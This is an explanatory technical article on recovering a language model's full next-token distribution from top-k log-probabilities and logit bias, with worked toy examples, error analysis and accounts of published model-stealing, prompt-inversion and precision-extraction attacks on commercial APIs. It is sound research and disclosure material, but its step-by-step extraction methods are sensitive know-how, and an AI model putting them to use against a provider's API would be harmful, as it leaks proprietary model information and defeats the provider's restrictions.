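# Recovering a language model's full next-token distribution from top-k log-probabilities and logit bias

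## What does a language model API show, and what does it leave out?

A language model is a program that reads a text and computes the probability of each token that could come next. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size as 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

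The next-token distribution is the complete set of probabilities at one position, one for each vocabulary entry. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can print it in full. Customers use most commercial models through an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts a prompt over the internet and returns a reply containing a few of those probabilities or none. Many APIs have also let customers raise or lower the scores of particular tokens before the software chooses one. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups showed that customers can rebuild the whole distribution from a few visible probabilities and an adjustable score, or from the adjustable score alone if they send more queries.

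### From the hidden vector to a probability

Typical language models end in the same two steps. A neural network, usually a transformer, condenses the prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The length d is the hidden size, and it is far smaller than the vocabulary: between 4,096 and 8,192 in the LLaMA models. The last layer multiplies h by the output matrix W, which has v rows and d columns, v being the vocabulary size. Each row belongs to one token. The product is a list of v raw scores, the logits:

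z = Wh

Carlini and colleagues call W the "embedding projection matrix", while Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) call it the "softmax matrix" in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_v))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden size of two might produce h = (2, 1) for the prompt "The capital of France is".

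| Token | Row of W | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 5 | 148.41 | 0.8390 | −0.18 |
| the | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.1135 | −2.18 |
| a | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.0418 | −3.18 |
| fish | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0057 | −5.18 |

The last column holds the natural logarithm of the probability, which is the form in which APIs usually report it. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and every other value is negative. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

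log p_i = z_i − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_v))

so a log-probability is just the logit minus a constant that all tokens share. In the toy model the four exponentials add up to 176.89, whose logarithm is 5.18, and each entry in the last column is the logit less 5.18.

### The common shift

Add 10 to all four logits. Every exponential grows by the same factor, about 22,000, and so does their sum, and the factor cancels in the division. The probabilities do not move. The same holds for any constant c:

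softmax(z_1 + c, …, z_v + c) = softmax(z_1, …, z_v)

Even someone who knows the entire distribution therefore cannot tell whether the logits were 5, 3, 2 and 0 or 15, 13, 12 and 10. The probabilities do determine the differences between logits, because the shared constant cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another: log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j. For "Paris" and "the", the log-probabilities differ by −0.18 + 2.18 = 2, and the logits differ by 5 − 3 = 2.

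The differences between logits are enough to recover the distribution. We can set the logit of a reference token R, usually the most likely one, to zero, measure every other logit relative to it, and apply softmax. The unknown absolute level of the logits doesn't affect the result, but it does limit anyone who wants to copy the model itself. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) proved in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* that adding the same row to every row of the last layer's matrix changes no probability, so probabilities can determine that layer only up to such an addition.

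The rule applies to the numbers that enter the softmax function. Some models first pass their logits through a soft cap, s·tanh(z/s), which compresses large scores towards a ceiling s. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every logit before the cap can change the capped scores by different amounts. With s = 5, logits of 5 and 3 are 1.12 apart after the cap, but if both are first raised by 10, they are only 0.03 apart. This should matter little for recovering probabilities as long as the API adds the customer's logit bias after the cap, because the customer then measures the capped scores. If the API added the bias before the cap, the recovery calculation would no longer be correct.

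Shift invariance holds in exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this rounding. In the common 32-bit format, representable numbers just above 32 are twice as far apart as those just below it. Consider two tokens with logits 30 and 28, and a second pair with both logits lower by one eighth, 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs give identical probabilities. The attack adds 2 to the first token's logit and slightly more than 4 (4 + 3·2⁻²¹) to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would then score slightly higher in both cases. With rounding, the first pair ties at 32, where the spacing is too coarse to represent the small excess. The lowered pair lands just below 32, where the finer spacing preserves a margin and the second token wins. If the software breaks ties in favour of the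 first token, the returned token distinguishes the two cases. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the scores, at most 52 such queries recover the absolute logits of two tokens.

In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues searched for values of the shared constant that turn 20 returned log-probabilities back into numbers that a given format can represent. They inferred that GPT-4 computed its logits in a 32-bit format and GPT-4o in a 16-bit one. Recovering a distribution requires neither result, but in practice the returned log-probabilities reveal more about the shared constant than the algebra suggests.

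### What the customer sees and what the customer can change

This section takes its remaining terms from OpenAI's documentation because Carlini's team and Finlayson's both tried their methods on OpenAI's models. With top-k access, a customer can ask for the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position. The largest k was 5 in OpenAI's guide *Using logprobs* (2023). It is 20 in the later reference page, *Create chat completion*, where OpenAI warns that support for parameters can differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

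In one example in the guide, a model classifies a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. The API returns two tokens, "Art" with a log-probability of −0.028 (97.23 percent) and "Sports" with −4.278 (1.39 percent). It doesn't show how the remaining 1.38 percent is divided among the rest of the vocabulary.

That remainder is negligible for choosing the next word, but Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tested whether it carries information. In 100 Wikipedia texts, they replaced one word of the first sentence with a synonym and compared the model's distributions before and after the swap, at growing distances from the changed word. A standard measure of difference that gives most weight to the most likely tokens can fall to zero, but a bit-by-bit comparison of all the numbers still showed differences. Morris and colleagues attribute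 these to traces of the earlier text that survive among the improbable tokens.

At four bytes per number, the full distribution over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes up 400 kilobytes for every generated token. Finlayson and colleagues name size and expense as the likely reason providers don't return all of it. They add that providers may also want to prevent abuse, because full outputs help others train imitations of a model.

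Logit bias is the adjustable score. The customer names a token and a number B, and the API adds B to that token's logit. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes amount to a ban on the token or a guarantee that it wins. At the time of their experiments, Carlini and colleagues report, OpenAI let a customer bias up to 300 tokens in one query. Writing b for the list of all biases, with zeros for the tokens left alone, they describe the interface as

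reply = the k largest entries of log softmax(Wh + b)

In the toy model, a bias of 6 on "fish" raises its logit from 0 to 6 and its probability from 0.0057 to 0.6964, while the probability of "Paris" drops to 0.2562. A customer with top-2 access now sees "fish", whereas without the bias they would have seen only "Paris" and "the". The value shown for "fish" depends on both the model's own score and the bias, but the customer knows the bias and can remove its effect with a short calculation.

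The last setting is temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before softmax. High values flatten the distribution and make the choice of token more random. At temperature zero, the API picks the token with the highest logit, called the argmax. If the reply contains that token and no probabilities, the customer has argmax access. The same request can still return different results, and OpenAI states that it does not guarantee identical ones.

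These features combine into a handful of access levels, from the most generous to the least.

| Access level | What one query returns | What the customer controls | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logits | All v raw scores | Prompt | Nothing that affects the probabilities |
| Top-k with bias | The k most likely tokens after the bias, with log-probabilities | Prompt and biases | The other v − k tokens |
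| Top-1 with bias | The most likely token after the bias, with its log-probability | Prompt and biases | Every other token |
| Argmax with bias | The highest-scoring token after the bias | Prompt and biases | All probabilities |
| Samples only | One token, drawn at random according to the distribution | Prompt | All probabilities |

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API at the first level. They analysed that level anyway, because their attacks on more restrictive APIs first rebuild the logits and then proceed as if the API had returned them. Morris and colleagues also consider an API that reports the probability of any token the customer names. With such an API, a customer could recover the full distribution by requesting the probability of each token in the vocabulary.

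A customer who sees only samples can estimate token probabilities by repeating the prompt and counting how often each token appears. This works for frequent tokens, but much of the vocabulary can have probabilities below one in a million, and each of those tokens appears less than once per million samples on average. Logit bias lets the customer raise the probability of such tokens enough to observe them.

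### The recovery problem

The problem is to find the probability of each of the v tokens to a stated precision, for one fixed prompt and one of the access levels, using only the API's replies, without knowledge of W or h and without clues such as response times. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, base their cost estimate for the method without log-probabilities on a precision of 10⁻⁶, whereas Carlini and colleagues count how many bits of the recovered logits agree with the true ones. Because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, the v − 1 logit differences from a reference token are enough to determine the distribution. An unbiased query with k = 20 reveals 20 values out of perhaps 100,000, and sending it again reveals the same 20, so recovering the rest depends on choosing the biases well.

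Researchers have wanted the full distribution for different reasons. Morris and colleagues used it to reconstruct prompts that a service hides from its users, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) continues this work. Carlini and colleagues used it to copy part of a model. Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in holding providers accountable, for instance by detecting unannounced changes to a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* is also about detecting such changes.

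### How the methods developed

The algebra is older than the attacks on commercial chatbots. In 2021 Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied text classifiers that consist of a public encoder, such as Google's BERT, and a private last layer. An attacker can run the public encoder and so knows the hidden vector for every input. The API returns the log-probability of each class. Subtracting the first class's value from the others removes the constant they share and leaves a system of linear equations for the private layer. When the owner had left the encoder unchanged in training, about 1,500 queries to a BERT-based classifier produced a copy that agreed with the original on every test input. But those classifiers had only two or three output classes and the API reported all of them, so the attacker didn't have to recover any missing part of the distribution.

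Morris and colleagues took that step in November 2023. They needed a language model's full next-token distribution to infer its prompt, and showed how to recover it from argmax access by searching for the smallest logit bias that makes each token the model's top choice. Co-author Justin Chiu did most of the work on the algorithm behind openlogprobs, the paper's open-source code. Matthew Finlayson contributed an exact solution that needs no search, for APIs that return log-probabilities. His short note *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* gives the derivation.

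Two independent papers followed in March 2024, one by Carlini and colleagues and one by Finlayson and colleagues. Both observed that a model's hidden size is much smaller than its vocabulary, which confines its outputs to a small part of the space of conceivable outputs, and both used this to learn unpublished facts about OpenAI's models. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the post that accompanied the Carlini paper of the same title, the group found the method in 2020, realized only in October 2023 that it would work against commercial APIs, had a working attack in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which the group says made the attack considerably more expensive but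 not impossible.

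## How do top-k log-probabilities and a logit bias reveal every token's probability?

A customer can use logit bias to push any token into the list of k tokens that the API returns, and then calculate the log-probability the token had without the bias. The customer obtains the whole distribution by doing this for every token in the vocabulary, a few at a time.

Carlini and colleagues start with a hypothetical API that returns logits. They add a large bias B to k tokens, read those tokens' logits, and subtract B to recover the original values. Subtracting B is not enough for log-probabilities, because raising one token's logit also increases the sum in the softmax formula, which lowers the log-probability of every other token.

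Lowering every logit in the toy model by 2 gives "Paris", "the", "a" and "fish" logits of 3, 1, 0 and −2 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The API returns the top two tokens (k = 2), and the customer adds a bias of B = 10 to the logit of "fish".

| Token | Logit | Logit after the bias | Exponential | Log-probability after the bias | In the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 3 | 20.09 | −5.008 | Yes |
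| the | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | −7.008 | No |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −8.008 | No |
| fish | −2 | 8 | 2,980.96 | −0.008 | Yes |

Subtracting 10 from the returned value for "fish" gives −10.008, but its true log-probability is −5.176. They differ by 4.83 because the bias raised the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated logits from 3.18 to 8.01. The customer doesn't see either logarithm, so any recovery method has to cancel them or work them out from the reply.

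The table applies only if the API adds the bias before it computes the log-probabilities. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes a production engine that works in this order, so the log-probabilities it returns reflect any change a request makes to the logits. The experiments there forced the engine to reproduce a fixed text, and the researchers had to record the log-probabilities before the forcing altered them. Recovering a distribution requires this order because an API that computes log-probabilities before adding the bias, as OpenAI's did after Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, returns the same k values whatever bias the customer adds. The customer can check the order with one query by putting a large bias on an unlikely token and seeing whether that token appears in the list.

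### Measuring against a reference token

Let R be the most likely token when there is no bias, and let y_i stand for the log-probability that a reply gives for token i. The customer adds B to token i and leaves R alone. With N′ for the sum of all the exponentials after the bias, the reply contains

y_i = z_i + B − log N′

y_R = z_R − log N′

Both values come from the same reply and contain the same N′. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

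z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

For "fish" and "Paris" this gives −0.008 + 5.008 − 10 = −5, which is the true difference, −2 − 3. The customer can do this subtraction without knowing N′, but both log-probabilities must come from the same reply, because N′ changes with each new choice of biased tokens.

Carlini and colleagues print the formula with the wrong sign on B, as z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i − B. Multiplying the derived equation by −1 shows that the last term should be + B. In the example, the printed version gives a gap of −15 instead of 5. This must be a misprint, since their experiments recovered logits accurately, but code that uses the printed formula will get every gap wrong by 2B. Finlayson and colleagues give the correct sign.

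A reply has room for k tokens and R occupies one place, so the customer can bias k − 1 others at once and measure them all against R. R always stays in the list because it outranks every unbiased token and at most k − 1 biased tokens can overtake it. If B is too small for one of the biased tokens, an unbiased token takes its place. The customer can see which token is missing and repeat the query with a larger bias. In the example, "fish" has to overtake "the" to be listed, so any B above 3 is enough. Finlayson and colleagues assume that no two logits differ by more than the largest bias the API accepts, which was 100 at OpenAI. Under that assumption, the maximum bias always works.

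The biases within a batch don't have to be equal either. Each token's equation uses that token's bias, so a customer who already knows the logits roughly can give larger biases to the least likely tokens.

The full procedure starts with one query without bias, which identifies R and returns its log-probability, log p_R. The customer then divides the other tokens into batches of k − 1, sends one query per batch and computes the gaps. There are two ways to turn gaps into probabilities. The customer can set z_R to zero and apply softmax to the complete list of gaps, which is possible only once the last batch is in. Or, as in the algorithm by Finlayson and colleagues, the customer can add each gap to the known value for R:

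log p_i = log p_R + y_i − y_R − B

For "fish" that is −0.176 − 5 = −5.176, a probability of 0.00565. The second route gives a token's probability as soon as its batch returns, so a single token needs only two queries. Because this route doesn't force the probabilities to sum to one, their sum also serves as a check on a complete recovery.

Recovering the probabilities of all v tokens in the vocabulary takes about v/(k − 1) queries. With 100,000 tokens, that is 25,000 queries at k = 5 and about 5,260 at k = 20. Reading several positions in one call could reduce these counts.

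### Recovering k tokens per query

The reference token R takes up one of the k places in every reply. This matters little at k = 20, but at k = 2 R takes half the places, and at k = 1 the method fails because a reply can't include both R and another token. Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues both found a way to do without R, using the fact that the probabilities of all v tokens, listed or not, add up to one in every reply.

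Suppose the customer adds B to k tokens and the reply lists exactly those k. Their returned probabilities add up to

s = e^(y_1) + … + e^(y_k)

and the tokens outside the list share the remaining 1 − s. Now remove the bias. The weight of each listed token shrinks by the factor e^−B, while the weights outside the list stay as they are. The new total is e^−B·s + (1 − s), or 1 − (1 − e^−B)s. Dividing each shrunken weight by this total turns the weights back into probabilities, and taking logarithms gives

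log p_i = y_i − B − log(1 − (1 − e^−B) Σ e^(y_j))

where the sum runs over the k listed tokens.

We can check the case k = 1 using only the value for "fish" from the reply in the table. Its returned log-probability of −0.008 corresponds to a probability of 0.99208. The expression inside the last logarithm is 0.00797, and its logarithm is −4.832. Subtracting this logarithm adds the 4.832 that subtracting B alone leaves out, so log p = −0.008 − 10 + 4.832 = −5.176, and p is 0.00565, as before.

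With k = 2, the customer can raise "a" and "fish" together by 10. The API returns probabilities of 0.879995 and 0.119094, and the formula converts them to 0.0418 and 0.00565. A query without bias returns "Paris" and "the", so two queries recover all four tokens, while the reference-token method needs three. The example needs six digits because the formula subtracts s, here 0.999089, from a number very close to it. For large B, this subtraction loses much of the accuracy.

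Finlayson and colleagues write the result differently. With p′_i for the returned probability e^(y_i), their equation is

p_i = p′_i / (e^B − e^B Σ p′_j + Σ p′_j)

Multiplying the numerator and the denominator by e^−B gives

p_i = e^−B p′_i / (1 − Σ p′_j + e^−B Σ p′_j)

The denominator is the same total as above, 1 − (1 − e^−B)s, so the two papers have the same formula.

In his note, Finlayson derives the one-token case through odds, the ratio of a token's probability to the probability of everything else. A bias multiplies the token's weight by e^B and leaves all other weights alone, so it multiplies the odds by exactly e^B:

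p / (1 − p) = e^−B · p′ / (1 − p′)

The returned odds for "fish" are about 125.2 to 1. Multiplying them by e^−10 gives 0.005686, which is again a probability of 0.00565. The odds version may be the easiest to remember, and it shows that the customer needs no information about the other tokens, because the bias doesn't change their proportions relative to each other.

The formula requires every biased token to appear in the reply. If one is missing, s omits its probability and all the results are wrong. B must therefore be larger than the reference-token method requires, because each biased token must now outrank even the most likely unbiased one. The list can also include an unbiased token, as long as the customer leaves it out of the sum. Its true probability is e^y divided by the same total. In the table's reply, "Paris" has a returned probability of 0.00668, so its true probability is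 0.00668 / 0.00797, or 0.839. That one reply therefore gives the absolute probabilities of both "fish" and "Paris", and a customer who uses a reference token can check p_R in every batch without an extra request.

Recovering k tokens per query reduces the number of queries to v/k. At k = 5, this takes 20,000 queries instead of 25,000, but at k = 20 the reduction is only about 5 percent.

### Lowering tokens instead of raising them

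Negative biases work as well. Finlayson describes a variant for customers who want the most likely tokens first. They read the top k tokens without a bias, subtract B from each, and so bring the next k into view. Then they subtract B from all the tokens known so far and repeat. If P is the total probability of the tokens already known, lowering them reduces the sum of all weights from 1 to 1 − (1 − e^−B)P, and a newly visible token has

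p_i = e^(y_i) (1 − (1 − e^−B)P)

In the example, "Paris" and "the" have a combined probability of P = 0.952575. Lowering both of their logits by 10 produces the same reply as raising those of "a" and "fish" by 10, because the two settings differ only by a common shift of all four logits. The unbiased probability of "fish" is 0.119094 × 0.047469, or 0.00565. This variant finds tokens in order of probability, so the customer doesn't have to guess which ones matter, but each query must lower the logit of every token found so far. Under OpenAI's former limit of 300 biased tokens per query, it could reach only the top 300 + k tokens.

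To find out how little access would be enough, Carlini and colleagues devised an API much more restrictive than any they expected a provider to build. It returns only the most likely token and its log-probability, and the only bias it accepts is −1. A customer can't use this bias to make an improbable token appear in the reply, but they can lower that token's logit, which makes the top token's reported log-probability rise slightly.

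Let N be the sum of the exponentials without a bias. A bias of −1 on token t multiplies its exponential by 1/e, which changes the sum to

N′ = N (1 + (1/e − 1) p_t)

The top token keeps its logit, so its log-probability changes only through the sum. With y_top for its value before the bias and y′_top for its value afterwards,

y_top − y′_top = log(1 + (1/e − 1) p_t)

and solving for p_t gives

p_t = (exp(y_top − y′_top) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

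The paper's main text calls this quantity the token's log-probability, but the appendix derivation shows that it is the probability itself.

When the customer lowers the logit of "fish" by 1, the log-probability of "Paris" rises from −0.17552 to −0.17194. Subtracting the new value from the old gives −0.00358. Exponentiating that and subtracting one gives −0.003574, and dividing by −0.6321 gives 0.00565, the probability of "fish". The customer can recover the full distribution with one query without a bias and one biased query for each remaining token. But for a token with a probability of one in a million, the top token's log-probability moves by only about 0.0000006, and an API that rounds to five decimal places hides the change.

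Nothing in the derivation depends on the number −1. For any bias b on token t,

p_t = (exp(y_top − y′_top) − 1) / (e^b − 1)

so long as the reply still shows the original top token. If an API returned one log-probability and allowed free choice of b, a positive bias just short of making "fish" win would be much easier to measure. A bias of 4 would lower the log-probability of "Paris" by 0.26, about 74 times the change that a bias of −1 produces.

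Morris and colleagues had already used the same change in the top token's log-probability. Their bias is large enough to lift the target word into first place, so they need top-2 access to see the displaced word's log-probability as well. They compute the sum of the exponentials from the change in the displaced word's log-probability, then use that sum and the target's returned value to compute the target's original log-probability. In the printed derivation the bias adds e^b to the sum, where it should add (e^b − 1)·exp(z_t). The omission is harmless because it amounts to choosing one particular common shift for the logits, which cancels when they subtract the logarithm of the sum in the last step. The simpler formula above needs only the top token's two log-probabilities, which is why Carlini and colleagues could reduce the requirement to top-1 access with any nonzero bias.

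### Arbitrary biases as a system of equations

All the methods above require the customer to choose the biases and know which tokens the API will return. Carlini and colleagues also give a general method for customers who do not fully control the biases or the returned tokens. It treats each returned log-probability as one equation in the unknown logits.

Write x_j = exp(z_j) for the weight of token j. If a query with biases b_1, …, b_v returns token i with log-probability y, the softmax formula gives

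e^y = e^(b_i) x_i / (e^(b_1) x_1 + … + e^(b_v) x_v)

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and dividing by e^y leaves

e^(b_1) x_1 + … + e^(b_v) x_v − e^(b_i − y) x_i = 0

This equation is linear in the weights, even though softmax is exponential in the logits, and the customer knows every coefficient. A reply with k entries gives k such equations.

Three returned values are enough for the toy model. Without a bias, "Paris" has a probability of 0.8390 and "the" of 0.1135. With a bias of 10 on "fish", "fish" has 0.9921. In the order of the table, and with rounded coefficients, the equations are

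−0.192 x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 = 0

x_1 − 7.807 x_2 + x_3 + x_4 = 0

x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 175.9 x_4 = 0

The true weights, 20.09, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.14, satisfy all three equations. Every right-hand side is zero, so any multiple of these weights is also a solution, including four zeros. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number c adds log c to every logit. This is the common shift again, so further queries cannot determine the scale of the weights.

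The customer therefore has to choose one more equation. Setting x_1 = 1 fixes the first token's logit at zero, as the reference-token method does for R. Requiring all the weights to add up to one instead makes them equal to the probabilities, and the three equations then give 0.839, 0.1135, 0.0418 and 0.00565. The third value belongs to "a", which neither reply needed to list because its probability is one minus the sum of the other three.

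The added equation is only a convention. A customer who wants the original logits needs the true value of one logit, which the rounding attack by Chen and Gong can supply. The customer can then add the known gaps to that value to get the others.

For a vocabulary of v tokens, the customer needs at least v − 1 returned log-probabilities in addition to the normalising equation. These must also be independent, meaning that the matrix of coefficients has a nonzero determinant. For instance, the value for "Paris" in the biased reply adds no information in exact arithmetic, because it follows from the other three answers.

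With rounded data, such surplus answers become useful. Each returned value then contains a small error, the equations contradict one another slightly, and no set of weights satisfies them all. The customer can look instead for the weights that make the sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible. This is the method of least squares. If Â is the matrix of coefficients, with the normalising equation x_1 = 1 as its first row, the solution satisfies

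Â^T Â x = Â^T (1, 0, …, 0)

where Â^T is Â with rows and columns exchanged. Carlini and colleagues point out that extra answers can make the recovered values more precise. That depends on how the customer scales the equations. Multiplying an equation by 1,000 leaves its exact solutions unchanged but makes its mismatch count a million times as much in the sum of squares, and a bias of 10 already multiplies a coefficient by about 22,000. A careful implementation would rescale the rows according to the expected error in each.

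Carlini and colleagues say their system is almost identical to the one Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues solved for text classifiers, but a full vocabulary makes it much larger. With 100,000 tokens, Â has ten billion entries, and storing them all at eight bytes each takes 80 gigabytes.

Well-chosen biases avoid solving it as a whole. When the customer adds the same B to k tokens and all k come back, each of the k equations takes the form

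e^(B − y_i) x_i = N + (e^B − 1)(x_1 + … + x_k)

where N is again the sum of all v weights without a bias. The right-hand side is identical for all k tokens. Call it C. Then x_i = C·e^(y_i − B), and putting this back into the equation gives C = N / (1 − (1 − e^−B)s). With N set to one, the result is the formula for k tokens per query. Carlini and colleagues reach it by inverting a k-by-k matrix with the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard shortcut for matrices of this shape. The large system thus breaks up into v/k small ones, and the customer can solve each as soon as its reply arrives.

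## How accurate is the recovery, and what if the API is inconsistent?

In exact arithmetic, every method that reads log-probabilities recovers the true distribution. But real APIs round their numbers, and even a tiny rounding error can make the formula that recovers k tokens per query give a completely wrong answer.

### Why a large bias breaks the k-per-query formula

In the toy model, "Paris", "the", "a" and "fish" have logits of 3, 1, 0 and −2. Adding a bias of B = 20 to "fish" raises its logit to 18 and its exponential to about 65.7 million, while the exponentials of the other three logits sum to about 23.8. "Fish" now has all but 0.00000036 of the probability, so its log-probability is about −0.00000036, which an API that rounds to six decimals returns as zero.

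For a single biased token, the formula is log p = y − B − log(1 − (1 − e^−B)e^y). With B = 20 and y = 0, the last logarithm is log(e^−20) = −20, so log p = 0 − 20 + 20 = 0. The customer concludes that "fish" has a probability of 1, when the true value is 0.00565. The odds version that Finlayson derives, by contrast, fails visibly because it divides by 1 − p′, which is now zero.

Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation. The formula computes the small share of probability that the unbiased tokens still hold by subtracting a number very close to 1 from 1. The leading digits cancel, and what remains is largely rounding error. Even with a seventh decimal, the API would return −0.0000004 and the formula would give 0.0051, about 9 percent too low.

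If D is the expression inside the last logarithm, the formula multiplies a small error in y by 1/D, so the resulting error depends heavily on the bias.

| Bias on "fish" | Its probability after the bias | D | Factor by which an error grows | Error in log p from six-decimal rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6964 | 0.305 | 3.3 | up to 0.0000016 |
| 10 | 0.9921 | 0.00797 | 125 | up to 0.00006 |
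| 15 | 0.999946 | 0.000054 | 18,500 | up to 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.99999964 | 0.00000036 | 2.7 million | the formula returns p = 1 |

Customers can't restore digits that the server has dropped by using more precise arithmetic. An API that returns every digit it computes has the same problem at a slightly larger bias, because servers usually compute log-probabilities in a 32-bit format whose numbers just above 1 are 0.00000012 apart. With a bias of 22 on "fish", the other tokens add only 0.00000005 to a sum that starts at 1, so the sum rounds to exactly 1 and the log-probability comes out as zero. At OpenAI's maximum bias of 100, the version of the formula by Finlayson and colleagues contains e^100, a 44-digit number that is too large for a 32-bit format.

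The reference-token method avoids this subtraction from 1. With k = 2 and the same bias of 20, the reply lists "fish" at 0.000000 and "Paris" at −15.000000. The gap is 0 + 15 − 20 = −5, which is correct. "Paris" has a probability of only 0.0000003 in this reply, but the logarithm preserves its leading digits. Rounding the two values can shift the gap by at most 0.000001, whatever the bias. Finlayson and colleagues found the k-per-query formula severely unstable, so they chose this more stable method, which recovers one fewer token per query.

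Very large biases still make the reference-token method slightly less accurate. At B = 100, the log-probability of "Paris" would be about −95. Near that value, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0000076 apart, eight times the spacing near −15.

### Choosing the bias

A bias can also be too small. "Fish" needs a bias of more than 5 to overtake "Paris", and below that a top-1 API never returns it. The k-per-query formula needs a bias that is neither too small nor too large, and when a batch of tokens shares one bias, there may be no such value. Suppose the batch contains "fish" and another token with a logit of −18. Lifting the second token above "Paris" takes a bias of more than 21, which gives "fish" practically all the probability.

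Carlini and colleagues describe two ways around this. Justin Chiu's openlogprobs code starts with a low bias for the whole vocabulary, raises it for the tokens that have not yet appeared, and repeats until it has seen every token. The customer therefore reads each token at close to the lowest bias that makes it visible, and tokens of similar probability tend to appear in the same round. The drawback is that some replies contain no new tokens.

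The other remedy needs a rough estimate p̂ of the token's probability. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), Hayase and colleagues set B = −log p̂. They had such estimates because their search scores many strings that each differ by one token from a string already scored. If the estimate is right, the bias raises the token's weight from p to 1, while the other tokens keep their combined weight of 1 − p. The token's probability in the reply is then 1/(2 − p), slightly over one half, and the formula at most doubles an error. For "fish", the rule gives a bias of 5.18 and a returned probability of 0.501.

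The rule works better with an estimate that is too low than with one that is too high. If p̂ is ten times too low, errors grow by a factor of 11, which is still harmless with six decimals. If p̂ is ten times too high, "fish" remains less likely than "Paris" and the customer has to query the API again. A customer without an estimate could take one from a similar prompt. OpenAI applied one set of biases to a whole generated text, so Hayase and colleagues had to score a target string one token at a time, moving the earlier tokens into the prompt.

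### Measured precision

Carlini and colleagues compared recovered logits with the true ones and reported the average number of bits on which they agree. Each additional bit of agreement halves the error. If the error is relative, 10 bits of agreement means an error of about one part in a thousand.

| Method | Access | Bits of precision | Relative error, one part in | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
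|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top-5 | 23.0 | 8.4 million | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| k per query | Top-5 | 11.5 | 2,900 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of −1, top token only | Top-1 | 6.1 | 69 | 1.0 | 100,000 |

For a token whose logit lies 10 below the reference token's, these errors would change the recovered probability by about 0.0001 percent, 0.35 percent and 16 percent.

With top-5 access, the k-per-query method should need only 0.2 queries per logit. In practice it needed more than three times as many, because the customer often has to adjust the bias and query again, and its results were still worse than the reference-token method's. For both reasons, Carlini and colleagues used the reference-token method when they attacked OpenAI's production models. But their figures probably understate how accurate the k-per-query formula can be with good biases. If the customer sets each of the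 five biases by Hayase's rule, errors grow by a factor of about six, which is a loss of less than three bits, compared with the measured loss of 11.5 bits.

The third method does badly because the changes it measures in the top token's log-probability can be too small to show up even in an unrounded 32-bit reply. For a token with a probability of one in a hundred million, the change is much smaller than the gap between adjacent 32-bit values, so the bias usually leaves the reply unchanged. Some methods that use no log-probabilities are more precise, although they need several queries per logit.

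### What the number format allows

The 32-bit format stores 23 binary digits after the leading one, so the reference-token method recovers about as much as a 32-bit reply can carry. The model's own logits may be less precise, because many models compute in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range but stores only 7 binary digits after the leading one. BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and the spacing doubles at each power of two, reaching 0.125 between 16 and 32.

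In the post *precision extraction*, Zhang and colleagues search for the shared constant, which they call w. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values. If the first log-probability comes from a BF16 logit, w must be the difference between one of those values and that log-probability, so there are at most 65,536 candidates. The method adds each candidate to the next log-probability and discards it unless the result is within 0.00001 of a BF16 value, repeating this test through all 20 log-probabilities. If at least one candidate remains, the log-probabilities are consistent with BF16 logits.

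In one of the post's examples, w is 3.137399. Adding w to the log-probabilities −1.012399 and −2.371774 gives 2.125 and 0.765625, which are both exact BF16 numbers. The tolerance is necessary because the server's subtraction also rounds. Another recovered logit in the same example differs from its true value by 0.0000002.

The method tries formats from the coarsest to the finest and reports FP32, the 32-bit format, if none of the others fits. It identified GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as FP32, and GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models as BF16. For each model, at least 97 of 100 prompts gave the same answer. The BF16 results are stronger evidence, because 20 numbers are unlikely to fit such a coarse grid by chance. An FP32 result could also come from a 16-bit model whose server rescales the logits in 32-bit arithmetic before softmax. Zhang and colleagues could not check either result against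 the providers' records. In tests on a small open model with known formats, the method's main weakness was mistaking one 8-bit format for another, which happened in 11 percent of cases.

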